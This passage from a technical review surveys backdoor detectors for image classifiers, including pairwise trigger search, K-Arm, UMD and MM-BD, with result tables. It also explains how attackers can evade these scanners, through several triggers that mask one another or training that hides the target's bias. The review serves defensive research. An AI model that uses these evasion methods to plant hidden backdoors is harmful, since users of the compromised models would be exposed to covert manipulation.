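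Gradient descent cannot work directly on a count of misclassified pictures, because a tiny change in v usually leaves the count unchanged. The program therefore increases the average probability that the model gives to t. Although the program does not penalize large perturbations, v stays fairly small because it starts at zero and the program stops as soon as the model labels 80% of the pictures as t.

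The exact rate π matters little, since the detector caught at least 80% of the models whose trigger altered four pixels when π was between 0.4 and 0.9. Ten pictures per class were enough to catch more than 80% of those models, and the detection rate levelled off above 25.

For ten classes, the search produces 90 perturbations. The detector takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, r = 1/d(v), so a suspiciously small perturbation gives a large value. It then has to estimate how these values would be distributed without a backdoor.

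Xiang, Miller and Kesidis assume that the attacker has at most one target label, so at most K−1 pairs can be infected. With ten classes, they set aside the nine largest reciprocals and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the other 81. If some of the nine belong to clean pairs, the 81 lack part of their upper tail. They allow for this by treating the 81 as values known to lie below the smallest of the nine, and then extend the curve to the full range.

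Let G(r) be the probability, under this curve, that a clean pair has a reciprocal of at most r. The detector calculates a p-value for the largest reciprocal in the model:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

If the pairs are independent, p is the probability that at least one of the 90 would reach r_max in a clean model. If p is below 0.05, the detector flags the model and reports the pair with the largest reciprocal. With 90 pairs, this requires an r_max that a single clean pair would exceed less than 6 times in 10,000.

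| Group of 25 CIFAR-10 models | Pairwise detector, five versions | Neural Cleanse, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| One source class, four altered pixels | 92–100% detected | 36–56% detected |
| One source class, faint chessboard | 92% detected | 16–64% detected |
| Nine source classes, faint chessboard | 100% detected | 88–100% detected |
| No backdoor | 100% passed | 72–96% passed |

The pairwise detector had to identify a correct source and target to succeed, while Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target. The main weakness of the comparison is that all 50 single-source models had the same attacked pair, automobiles labelled as trucks. The triggers were also additive, the kind the detector looks for. When the attacker pasted a patch over the picture, searching for a perturbation of the pixels failed, so Xiang, Miller and Kesidis searched for one in the output of the network's first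 convolutional layer instead.

The planted trigger does not have to be small for this method to work. In another 25 models, the planted chessboard had an L2 norm of 1.2, about the same as the average norm the search needed for a clean pair (1.24). For the attacked pair, the search found a fainter chessboard, with a norm of about 0.10, that was enough to activate the backdoor.

### When the trigger spreads to other classes

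Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also added the planted triggers to pictures from the eight classes that the attacker had not chosen. Many models also gave the target label to a large share of these pictures. Xiang and colleagues attribute this collateral damage to similarity between classes, because a trigger that works on the source class tends to work on classes that resemble it.

The effect makes it hard to tell which classes the attacker intended. A one-to-one backdoor that has spread to other source classes looks much like one planted with several, so the detector reports only the most extreme pair. Whenever it reported a source class the attacker hadn't chosen, the planted trigger still worked on more than 88% of that class's pictures.

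Neural Cleanse probably catches some one-to-one backdoors because their triggers also work on images from outside the source class. If a trigger works on most classes, the backdoor behaves almost like an all-to-one attack. Tang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detects a trigger more easily when it affects more images across all classes. Their own attack limits the trigger's effect on other classes, which is consistent with the attack's very low detection rate.

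The same effect can distort the pairwise test's statistics. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted the Gamma curve to all 90 reciprocals instead of the lowest 81, detection fell from 92% to 48% for the four-pixel trigger and from 92% to 44% for the single-source chessboard. One attacked pair out of 90 should barely affect the fit, but several affected pairs stretch the upper tail so much that they no longer stand out.

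### The cost of searching every pair

Ten classes give 90 pairs, 43 traffic signs give 1,806, and the 1,283 people in YouTube Face give 1,644,806. If testing each pair took as long as Neural Cleanse takes to test one label, the ten-minute scan of the traffic-sign model would take seven hours, and the 5.2-hour scan of YouTube Face would take about nine months.

Testing every pair of classes requires more searches than testing every label, but the extra work can be smaller than the number of searches suggests. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis point out that each step of a label search processes pictures from K−1 classes, while each step of a pair search uses pictures from only one. If every class has the same number of pictures and every search takes the same number of steps, the two methods require the same amount of computation. On the ten-class models with a four-pixel trigger, the pairwise detector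 took 698 seconds and the label search took 912, because moving pictures from one class to the target label takes fewer steps than moving pictures from nine.

Even with that advantage, pairwise search is too slow to be practical on larger models. *MM-BD* compares several scanners on CIFAR-100, traffic signs and TinyImageNet, but replaces the pairwise search with one search per label because searching all pairs would take too long. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish a pairwise scan of a 23-class model in 15 hours. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 999,000 pairs, it needed two weeks per model.

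Shen and colleagues' scanner, K-Arm, is designed to search only promising pairs. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines to play next. Each "arm" is one possible search. There is one arm for every label, to find triggers that work on all classes, and one for every pair, so a model with 23 classes has 529 arms.

K-Arm first runs every arm for two short rounds. In each round, it looks for a smaller trigger that still works at least 99% of the time. After that, it works on one arm per round, picking the arm with the best score with 70% probability and a random arm otherwise. Arms score higher if their trigger has been shrinking quickly or is already small.

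The random choices help when the true target doesn't have the smallest trigger early in the search. In a sample of backdoored models, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% after the two opening rounds. By the end of the search, this had risen to about 90%, but some other trigger was still smaller in roughly one model in ten.

The opening rounds take a lot of computation when there are hundreds of thousands of arms, so K-Arm also discards many arms before it starts. Poisoned training tends to make the model score the target label slightly higher even on clean pictures of the source class. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target is among the model's top quarter of labels for at least 90% of the source class's clean pictures. The equivalent filter for all-to-one backdoors cut the number of label searches on ImageNet from 1,000 to 20.

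Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from four rounds of the TrojAI programme's competition. Over rounds 2 to 4, the filter cut the average scan from 1,773 to 138 seconds, while detection accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. An attacker can weaken the filter by training the model to hide its bias towards the target label. In one test on ten CIFAR-10 models, this reduced detection from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%.

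Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, do not choose a target in advance. Their program alters a picture until the model changes its label, then records the new label. If the model labels altered 1s as 7s unusually often, (1, 7) is a suspect pair. The first stage of this method took 0.27 seconds per picture on traffic signs, compared with 74.84 for Neural Cleanse. However, a high count may not indicate a backdoor, since a clean model may also make some mistakes more often than others, such as reading altered 4s as 9s.

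### What happens to contamination

Comparing pairs instead of labels also helps detect all-to-all backdoors, which infect every label but only K of the K(K−1) pairs, a share of 1/(K−1).

| Backdoor | Infected labels, 10 classes | Infected pairs, 10 classes | Infected pairs, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 10% | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| All-to-one | 10% | 10% | 2.3% |
| All-to-all, one trigger | 100% | 11% | 2.4% |
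| Three separate triggers | 30% | 30% | 7.0% |
| A separate trigger for every label | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a single trigger, clean pairs are therefore always a large majority. This holds even with collateral damage, because a trigger that sends 80% of a class's pictures to one label cannot also send 80% of them to another. In the earlier calculation, masking hid infected values 3.5 standard deviations from the clean mean only once they made up about a quarter of the list, which is well above the 11% here.

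Testing every pair helps only if the scanner compares the norms of all the pairs in one list. If it kept only the smallest norm for each label, all ten targets of an all-to-all backdoor would again have small norms, and none would stand out as an outlier.

Testing pairs instead of labels does not help detect separate triggers. Each trigger works on all K−1 classes other than its target, so m triggers infect m(K−1) of the K(K−1) pairs. That share is m/K, the same as the share of infected labels. Setting aside the K−1 largest values does not help much either. With three separate triggers and ten classes, 27 pairs are infected, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis' method would set aside only nine. The other 18 infected pairs would make up 22% of the values it treats as clean.

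### Clean pairs with small triggers

A drawback of the pairwise search is that some clean pairs need only a small trigger. A pattern that turns only cats into dogs can exploit the features the two animals share, whereas one that turns every other class into "dog" must also overcome the features of aeroplanes and ships. The norm for a label is at least as large as the norm for its hardest pair, but the pairwise search also tests the easiest pairs. Natural backdoors, which affect some whole labels in clean models, are therefore likely to be more common among pairs.

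While testing UMD, Xiang and colleagues measured the consequence by applying a plain MAD test to the triggers of all 90 class pairs in CIFAR-10 models. The test flagged all 40 backdoored models, including the ten with an all-to-all backdoor, which a test on labels can hardly detect. It also flagged all ten clean models, although the researchers had aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Choosing a different confidence level did not solve the problem.

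One pair out of 90 is enough to cause a false alarm. By the formula for many comparisons given earlier, the threshold for 90 values is 3.25 scaled MADs. Suppose the pairs in a clean model have a median norm of 60, and half of the norms lie between 48 and 80. The reciprocals of the norms then have a median of 1/60 and a MAD of 1/240, so the test flags any pair whose norm is below about 27. A pair of similar classes could easily fall below that, since it only has to be less than half as hard to confuse as a typical pair.

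The test was much better at ranking pairs than at telling whether a model was backdoored. In the backdoored models, it picked out 72% to 94% of the attacked pairs on average, depending on the label map. Small size therefore helps identify which pairs the attacker chose, but it does not show that a model is backdoored.

The 2020 pairwise detector flagged none of its 25 clean models, but it did not match that result in Xiang and colleagues' later comparison. The table shows the share of backdoored models that the pairwise detector and K-Arm each detected, with 20 models per entry.

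| Label map | Pairwise detector, CIFAR-10 | K-Arm, CIFAR-10 | Pairwise detector, traffic signs | K-Arm, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 55% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Some source classes, each with its own target | 30–40% | 65–90% | 30–55% | 80–95% |
| All-to-all, random map | 45% | 45% | 55% | 75% |

The pairwise detector also flagged three of ten clean CIFAR-10 models and eight of ten clean traffic-sign models, a higher rate than for backdoored traffic-sign models. Half of the attacks used patches, which its search on pixels cannot reconstruct well. This may explain many of the misses but not the false alarms.

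K-Arm did better. It flags a model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, rather than comparing the model's class pairs with one another. But Xiang and colleagues chose that size so that K-Arm would flag 5% of clean models, using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A user would not normally have such models.

Two of these methods try to correct for similar classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis estimate how large a perturbation would produce the mistakes the model already makes between two classes, and add that amount to the pair's measured size. They acknowledge that this fails when two classes are similar but the model rarely confuses them. Such a pair gets no correction, even though its trigger may be as small as a planted one.

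K-Arm compares how easily each class in a pair can be turned into the other. If cats and dogs are similar, a small pattern should be enough to turn cats into dogs, and another to turn dogs into cats. A backdoor planted to turn 1s into 7s doesn't make it easier to turn 7s into 1s. K-Arm therefore favours pairs that are much easier in one direction than in the other. In the TrojAI tests, this raised its average accuracy from 78% to 89%, which suggests that similar classes had caused a large share of its errors.

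The check relies on the attacker using only one direction. A single trigger can swap two classes, sending 1s to 7 and 7s to 1, because its target can depend on the source class. Both directions would then be easy, just as they are for two classes that look alike.

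## Can affected class pairs be grouped before they are tested?

A trigger that swaps two classes gets past K-Arm's symmetry check, but it leaves another sign because it works in both directions. A pattern reconstructed to turn 1s into 7s should also turn 7s into 1s. In a clean model, a pattern that turns cats into dogs adds features of dogs, so it should not make the model label a dog as a cat.

UMD, the detector by Xiang and colleagues, looks for this kind of sharing among all class pairs. It reconstructs a trigger for every pair and picks out a group of pairs whose triggers also work for the other pairs in the group. It then checks whether the triggers in that group are unusually small.

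### Trying one pair's trigger on another

Let δ be the trigger that the program has reconstructed for the pair (s, t). Its transferability to another pair (s′, t′) is the share of pictures from class s′ that the model labels t′ when they carry δ:

TR((s, t) → (s′, t′)) = P(f(δ(x)) = t′), for pictures x from class s′

If the trigger for (1, 7) makes the model label 45 of 50 pictures of 2s as 5s, the transferability from (1, 7) to (2, 5) is 0.9. The transferability from (2, 5) to (1, 7) may differ, because it depends on the trigger reconstructed for (2, 5). Ten classes give 90 pairs and therefore 8,010 values. Computing them requires no further optimisation, since the program only adds each of the 90 triggers to some pictures of each class and counts the resulting labels.

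*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) measures how often the smallest change that alters one picture's label also alters the label of another picture from the same class. UMD extends this idea, called transferability, from single pictures to class pairs.

Xiang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, transferability distinguishes attacked pairs from clean ones. Suppose each trigger reconstructed for an attacked pair behaves exactly like the planted one, which succeeds on 90% of the pictures from every source class. Each reconstructed trigger then has a transferability of 0.9 to every other attacked pair. At most 10% of a source class's pictures can receive any other label, so the trigger's transferability to a clean pair with that source class is at most 0.1.

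The triggers of clean pairs may also transfer well to one another, and this argument does not rule that out. A pattern that turns 4s into 9s may work by adding features of a 9, which may also turn 7s into 9s. Xiang and colleagues found that triggers reconstructed from many pictures are especially likely to contain such features, and that they transfer best between pairs with the same target. High transferability is therefore not proof of a backdoor, and UMD uses it only to choose which pairs to test.

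### Finding the group

A group must contain at least two pairs and, as in any X2X attack, cannot use the same source class twice. With ten classes there are billions of possible groups, so UMD builds a group with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step.

In a simplified example with five class pairs, suppose the attacker's trigger turns 1s into 7s, 2s into 5s and 3s into 8s, and the other two pairs are clean. The numbers in this table are invented.

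| Trigger reconstructed for | on 1→7 | on 2→5 | on 3→8 | on 4→9 | on 7→9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→7 | – | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2→5 | 0.88 | – | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3→8 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4→9 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | – | 0.60 |
| 7→9 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | – |

A group's score is the average transferability among its members minus the average transferability between members and non-members, counting both directions. If the program starts with 1→7 and 2→5, the average among members is 0.89. The average between members and non-members is 0.30, because 3→8 is still outside the group, so the score is 0.59. Adding 3→8 lowers the first average to 0.85 and the second to 0.03, which raises the score to 0.82. Adding 4→9 as well would reduce the score to 0.28, so the program stops with the three attacked pairs.

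The program adds the third pair because of the subtraction. If the score were only the average inside the group, the program would have stopped at two pairs, because the average is 0.89 with two pairs and 0.85 with three.

A greedy search can also stop before it finds the best set of pairs. If it starts with 4→9 and 7→9, which share features of the digit 9, the score is 0.52 and adding any other pair lowers it. Xiang and colleagues therefore run the selection five times from different starting points and keep the best result.

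The selection also returns a group for a clean model, because some pairs always transfer to one another better than the rest. UMD therefore still has to test whether the group's triggers are too small to be natural.

### The changed outlier test

For this decision UMD uses the reciprocal of each trigger's size, as the pairwise detector does. It calculates the median and MAD from the pairs outside the group, and compares the group's own median with them:

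index = (median of 1/size in the group − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

The threshold is the one described earlier, which rises with the number of comparisons. For 80 to 90 pairs it is about 3.2.

In the earlier example of 90 pairs, the median norm was 60 and half of the norms lay between 48 and 80. Suppose the pairs outside the group have this distribution, and the group's three triggers have norms of 14, 16 and 22. The median of their reciprocals is 1/16, so the index is 7.4 and UMD flags the model. In a clean model, the group might have norms of 20, 52 and 66. A test on individual pairs would have flagged this model because of the norm of 20, but the group's median reciprocal is 1/52, which gives an index of only 0.4.

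The median protects UMD against a single natural backdoor, the problem that made a plain MAD test on all pairs flag every clean model. Leaving the group out of the reference values prevents masking, as long as the group contains most of the infected pairs. Using reciprocals removes the ceiling on the index.

The order of the two steps also matters. If UMD chose the group for its small triggers, the group would look unusual in clean models too. Choosing by transferability avoids this, as long as small triggers in clean models do not also tend to transfer well.

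The protection is weakest in a group of two, because the median of two values is their average. If a clean model's group had norms of 15 and 60, its index would be 4.0 and UMD would raise a false alarm because of one easily imitated pair.

### Results on 280 backdoored models

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on the same models as Neural Cleanse and K-Arm. There were 30 clean models and 280 backdoored ones across three datasets, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Imagenette. The backdoored models covered five label maps per dataset, and their trigger was either the faint X or the small patch. All the attacks had success rates above 78%.

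A defender does not know what kind of trigger to expect, so UMD ran twice on every model, once with the search for a perturbation and once with Neural Cleanse's search for a patch. It flagged the model if either run raised an alarm. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct verdicts, followed by the share of attacked pairs that UMD identified in the models it flagged.

| Models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
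|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 90%; 93% | 95%; 90% | 90%; 96% |
| Some source classes, each with its own target | 85–95%; 88–100% | 80–90%; 72–83% | 75–80%; 70–87% |
| All-to-all, random map | 95%; 98% | 100%; 86% | 100%; 65% |
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 80% |

All-to-all backdoors, which Neural Cleanse mostly missed, were among the easiest for UMD to detect, probably because more attacked pairs provide more evidence of a shared trigger when UMD selects pairs.

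UMD flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%, although Xiang and colleagues had set a false-alarm rate of 5%. Running two tests explains some of the excess. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, together they would flag about three of 30 clean models.

The pair detection rates measure the share of attacked pairs that UMD found, not the share of reported pairs that were really attacked. Xiang and colleagues don't count false pairs because UMD reports at most K of the K(K−1) pairs, so the share of clean pairs it wrongly reports is always small. But for a two-to-two attack on ten classes, UMD could report ten pairs, including both attacked ones, and score 100% even though the other eight were clean. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low rate for all-to-all attacks on Imagenette to natural backdoors.

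The next table compares UMD's results with those of the five other detectors, averaged over the five label maps. ABS looks for single neurons that push the model towards one label when stimulated. MNTD is a classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models.

| Detector | Threshold set with known models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | no | 91% | 91% | 85% |
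| K-Arm | yes | 74% | 87% | 77% |
| ABS | yes | 37% | 20% | 72% |
| Pairwise detector | no | 41% | 51% | 27% |
| MNTD | yes | 35% | 14% | 45% |
| Neural Cleanse | no | 31% | 42% | 30% |

K-Arm is the only method that comes close to UMD. It matched or beat UMD on all-to-one backdoors in all three datasets, and UMD's large lead on CIFAR-10 comes from maps with five or more targets. On traffic signs, UMD's lead is four models out of 100, which could be chance. Tuning the threshold on known models helped K-Arm catch more backdoors, but it also held K-Arm's false alarms to 5%, while UMD's were higher. UMD's practical advantage is that it needs no such models.

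A further experiment shows that the clustering itself matters. Xiang and colleagues tested a variant that formed no groups and used transferability only as a secondary statistic. In the CIFAR-10 tests with the faint X, the variant detected all 40 backdoored models but wrongly flagged six of the ten clean ones. The full method detected 38 and wrongly flagged one.

Raising the threshold for individual pairs is a simpler way to avoid false alarms. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses a cut-off of 7 MADs and catches all the attacked pairs under most of the attacks it tests. But it fails on an all-to-all attack with a BadNets trigger and on both attacks with WaNet, where clean pairs also have small triggers.

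The pairs UMD finds are good enough to use for repairing a model. Xiang and colleagues retrained the detected CIFAR-10 models using Wang and colleagues' method, adding each reconstructed trigger only to pictures of its source class. The average success rate fell from 98.1% to 1.4% for two-to-two attacks and from 89.9% to 11.2% for all-to-all attacks. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

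### A backdoor with only one pair

UMD detected eight of ten models with one-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10, even though such a backdoor targets only one class pair and UMD always selects at least two. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage to other classes, which creates further pairs for the group.

An attacker could remove those extra pairs by training the model to ignore the trigger on all other classes. UMD would then have to group the attacked pair with a clean one. The weakness of two-member groups could help here, because the average of one very large reciprocal and one ordinary one may still exceed the threshold. But UMD must first select the attacked pair. Because that pair has no partner to which its trigger transfers, a group of similar clean pairs may score higher and be selected instead.

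### Dependence on trigger inversion

Grouping only helps if the reconstructed triggers have effects similar to the planted one's. UMD's two standard searches don't suit WaNet, which warps the picture, or a trigger that blends a second image into it. For these, Xiang and colleagues searched for a common change in one of the network's internal layers, and UMD detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the label map. In its worst result, UMD detected six of ten models with an all-to-one attack that poisons pictures without changing their labels.

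The search settings also affect the result. UMD worked about equally well for any required success rate below 100%. Requiring 100% can fail because an all-to-all trigger rarely works on every picture of a class. Using more pictures made detection worse because the search then picks up class features that transfer between clean pairs.

A defender can notice the excess of class features without knowing whether the model is backdoored. With ten classes, the largest valid group has ten pairs and accounts for only 90 of the 8,010 transferability values. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 or more pictures per class and halving that number until no more than 180 values are high.

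UMD can use any inversion method, so a better one should improve it. But newer methods are not necessarily more reliable when the attacker poisons very little data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested two newer methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on patch triggers with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. UNICORN detected 54% of the backdoors and BTI-DBF 72%, compared with the 95% and 100% that their inventors had reported at 5% poisoning. Xiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks poisoned 300 pictures per source class, so we can learn little from their results about how UMD handles weakly learned triggers.

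### Tests by other researchers

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent evidence on UMD. It compares UMD with other scanners, including the paper's own, on five datasets and eight kinds of attack. Half of the models in each test were clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate. UMD's average accuracy was 75.4% on all-to-one backdoors and 76.1% on all-to-all backdoors, while K-Arm's fell from 65.0% to 54.2%.

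These results support the claim that UMD works about equally well for different label maps, but its accuracy is clearly lower here than Xiang and colleagues reported. Some other results are hard to interpret, such as Neural Cleanse's 23.1% accuracy in the all-to-all test, where a scanner that never raised an alarm would have scored 50%.

UMD did little better than guessing when the attacker had used adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. Its accuracy on such models was 58.0% for all-to-one and 57.7% for all-to-all backdoors.

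It also did worse than K-Arm on the public TrojAI models, about half of which have backdoors. In the first five rounds, Mirzaei and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| TrojAI round | UMD | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 82.0% |

Some TrojAI triggers are filters that change the whole image, which a search for a patch or a small perturbation may not reconstruct well. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) also reports mixed results. UMD identified the attacked pairs in four of nine settings, in some cases with scores below its threshold.

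UMD is also slow because it has to run a search for every class pair. Xiang and colleagues report that it takes roughly 0.3 to 4.3 hours per model, depending on the dataset. On the TrojAI models, Mirzaei and colleagues found that UMD took more than five hours per model in every round and more than 25 hours in round 4, while K-Arm took between 4 and 29 minutes. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that trigger inversion often requires too much computation and tuning for large-scale use.

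Two detectors from May 2026 avoid these searches by examining the model's weights, and neither groups class pairs. Yu and colleagues configured theirs with 70 clean and backdoored models, then tested it on 700 separate all-to-all models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also uses a configuration set in its all-to-all test. Without one, it compares a batch of downloaded models with one another. UMD is slower, but it can be used on a single model when the user has no others to compare it with.

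### Separate triggers

UMD assumes that each source class has one target, which is false when there are several triggers and each sends every class to its own label. A single group can hold only one trigger's pairs, so UMD would treat the other triggers' pairs as clean, as the pairwise detector does.

Xiang and colleagues therefore had UMD select five groups in turn and test each against the pairs outside all five. On ten CIFAR-10 models with three triggers each, this version flagged every model, found 28 of the 30 triggers, and wrongly flagged two groups.

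The extension works as long as enough clean pairs are left over. With a separate trigger for every label, all 90 pairs are infected. Five groups contain at most 50 of them, so the remaining pairs, which are supposed to be the clean baseline, also have small triggers. Forming more groups would only leave fewer pairs for the comparison. Since Wang and colleagues found that three of their four networks could hold a trigger for every label, an attacker could realistically defeat UMD this way.

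*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022) handles this case without comparing labels or pairs. It reconstructs a trigger from one picture, adds it to many others and measures the entropy of the resulting labels, which is zero if the labels are all the same. With ten classes, a trigger that works 99% of the time gives an entropy of at most 0.11 bits, however many other triggers the model contains. But an all-to-all trigger sends the ten classes to ten different labels, so if the classes are equally common and the trigger always works, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the same as for a pattern that has no effect on an accurate model.

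## Can labels be judged against a fixed standard instead of against each other?

The entropy test evaluates each reconstructed trigger separately, so other backdoors in the model cannot hide it. Most scanners still compare labels with one another, even those that measure something other than trigger size. Even with a better measurement, backdoors can mask one another if the scanner checks only whether the most extreme label differs from the rest.

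### A new statistic with the same comparison

MM-BD, the detector by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, does not reconstruct a trigger. It works with the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c for picture x, the margin of class c is its lead over the strongest rival:

margin = g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among the other classes

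For each label, MM-BD searches for the picture with the largest possible margin. It starts from 30 pictures of random noise, improves each by gradient ascent and keeps the best result. It works without clean pictures or assumptions about what the trigger looks like.

The target label should have an unusually large maximum margin because the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned picture, while normal pictures of a class vary. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. The network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

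For a linear classifier, Wang, Xiang and colleagues show how strong the trigger must be. Suppose the classifier gives every training picture its assigned label with a margin of at least τ. A clean picture x from source class s then satisfies g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ. After the attacker adds the trigger v, the target t has to win by the same amount, so g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities cancels the picture and leaves

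g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and then give the target an equal lead. This is only a lower bound, and it does not rule out a large margin for a clean class too.

To reach a verdict, MM-BD adapts the pairwise detector's p-value. It sets aside only the label with the largest margin, r_max, and fits a Gamma curve H to the other K−1 margins:

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

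MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05. On CIFAR-10, with 30 models for each of ten attacks, it identified the right target in 77% to 100% of the models. For the five attacks with only one source class, the rate was still 77% to 90%. A scan took 27 seconds, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

At the 0.05 level, MM-BD also flagged 11.3% of clean CIFAR-10 models, more than the expected 5%. Lowering the level to 0.005 removed these false alarms but cut the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the small number of margins, since nine values are not enough to fit the curve accurately. Setting aside the top label probably adds to the problem, because in a clean model it is just the highest of ten ordinary labels, and leaving it out makes the labels look more alike than they are.

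The test still assumes a single target. Suppose nine clean labels have margins of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23 and 24, and the target has 60. Under the fitted curve, a margin of 60 is almost impossible, so p is close to zero. If a second trigger raises one of the labels at 22 to 58, the curve is fitted to that label as if it were clean, and a maximum-likelihood fit gives p ≈ 0.02. A third trigger that raises a label from 20 to 56 brings p to about 0.2. MM-BD would then classify the model as clean, although three labels have margins more than twice any of the others.

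An attacker who controls training can produce masking without planting more backdoors. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to keep the target's margin small and to enlarge the margins of all other labels. The trigger succeeded 96.04% of the time, accuracy was 88.75%, and the test returned p = 0.34. The attack is slow. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for an ordinary training run of 60 passes.

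### Is detecting all-to-all attacks "ill-posed"?

Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot handle a model in which every label is a target. All the margins then come from infected labels, so there is no normal margin to compare them with. They call unsupervised anomaly detection in this case "clearly an ill-posed problem".

The argument holds for a test that only compares labels with one another. Ten similar margins could come from a clean model or from one with ten equally strong backdoors, and no outlier formula can distinguish the two cases.

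The model itself can still contain a usable comparison. A single all-to-all trigger leaves most class pairs clean, and UMD uses those pairs as its reference. A scanner loses this reference only when every label has its own trigger.

The defender can also use a standard from outside the model, which may come from other models, a definition of what counts as a backdoor, or a mathematical argument. Each source requires something that Neural Cleanse did not.

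| Method | What it measures | Where the standard comes from | What the defender must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD with a calibrated threshold | largest margin for each label | margins in clean models | comparable clean models |
| DeBackdoor | success rate of the best trigger it can find | the definition of a working backdoor | clean pictures, likely trigger types and a size limit |
| Expected transferability | how often a change made for one picture also works on another | a probability argument | clean pictures and an inversion method suited to the trigger |
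| DFBScanner | weights and biases in the final layer | the typical pattern in clean models | clean and backdoored models for each architecture and dataset |

The simplest standard is a fixed limit on trigger size, such as K-Arm's, but a limit that works for one dataset does not work for another. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* compares mask norms across several datasets. Within one dataset, the norms separate target labels from clean ones fairly well, but 96 × 96 pixel images generally produce larger masks than 32 × 32 images, for both target and clean labels.

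### Margins compared with those of clean models

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested whether their margin statistic could detect backdoors with many targets if the threshold came from clean models. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was the source for one randomly assigned target, and compared the margins with those from ten clean models. They measured detection by the partial area under the ROC curve, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag less than 25% of clean labels. The margins scored 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, which is an average detection rate of 98.8% over that range.

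The result is impressive, but each of the ten class pairs in these models had its own randomly generated patch, whereas the usual all-to-all backdoor has one shared trigger. If a patch always leads to label 7, the network can overfit label 7 to that patch. A shared trigger leads to a particular label only in combination with the true class, so a large margin for 7 would require a picture that combines the trigger with features of a 6. Such pictures may well exist, but this experiment does not measure their margins.

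The curve also compares labels, but a user needs to decide whether a whole model is backdoored. For a ten-label model to have a 5% false-alarm risk, only about 0.5% of clean labels could exceed the threshold. Ten clean models provide only 100 labels, which is too few to estimate that threshold.

A threshold calibrated on one set of models may not suit another. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which limits how much a network can learn from any single example. The margins of all labels fell considerably, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary models might have missed the backdoors. The original test detected all five. Unlike a fixed threshold, it compares labels within a model, so a change that affects all labels equally does not disturb it.

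The margin test is designed for a defender who has no clean models for the same task, so calibration gives up one of the test's own restrictions. Tuning does not guarantee success either. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* retested MM-BD on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, optimising its confidence threshold separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. MM-BD caught 38.67% of the backdoored models and flagged 21.43% of the clean ones. The paper attributes the gap from the original results to the small range of architectures in the original experiments. The retest adjusted the comparison between labels, not a limit on the margin itself, so it does not contradict the calibrated result. It does suggest that margins are less reliable across architectures than the first experiments implied.

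As with Neural Cleanse, a user can also repair the model without a verdict on whether it has a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues cap each neuron's activity as low as possible without changing the model's answers on a few clean pictures. This does not require a target label, so they could apply it to the ten models with ten targets each. It cut the average attack success rate to 1.7% and left accuracy at 89.3%. But with 20 clean pictures per class, attacks using a faint chessboard pattern still succeeded more than 99% of the time, because the pattern barely raises the neurons' activity.

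### A trigger that works is a backdoor

*DeBackdoor* judges a model against a fixed success rate. Attackers usually want a trigger that works at least 95% of the time, so *DeBackdoor* counts a model as backdoored if it has a trigger that reaches this rate, whether or not anyone planted it. The scanner looks for the most successful trigger and doesn't compare the trigger's size with anything.

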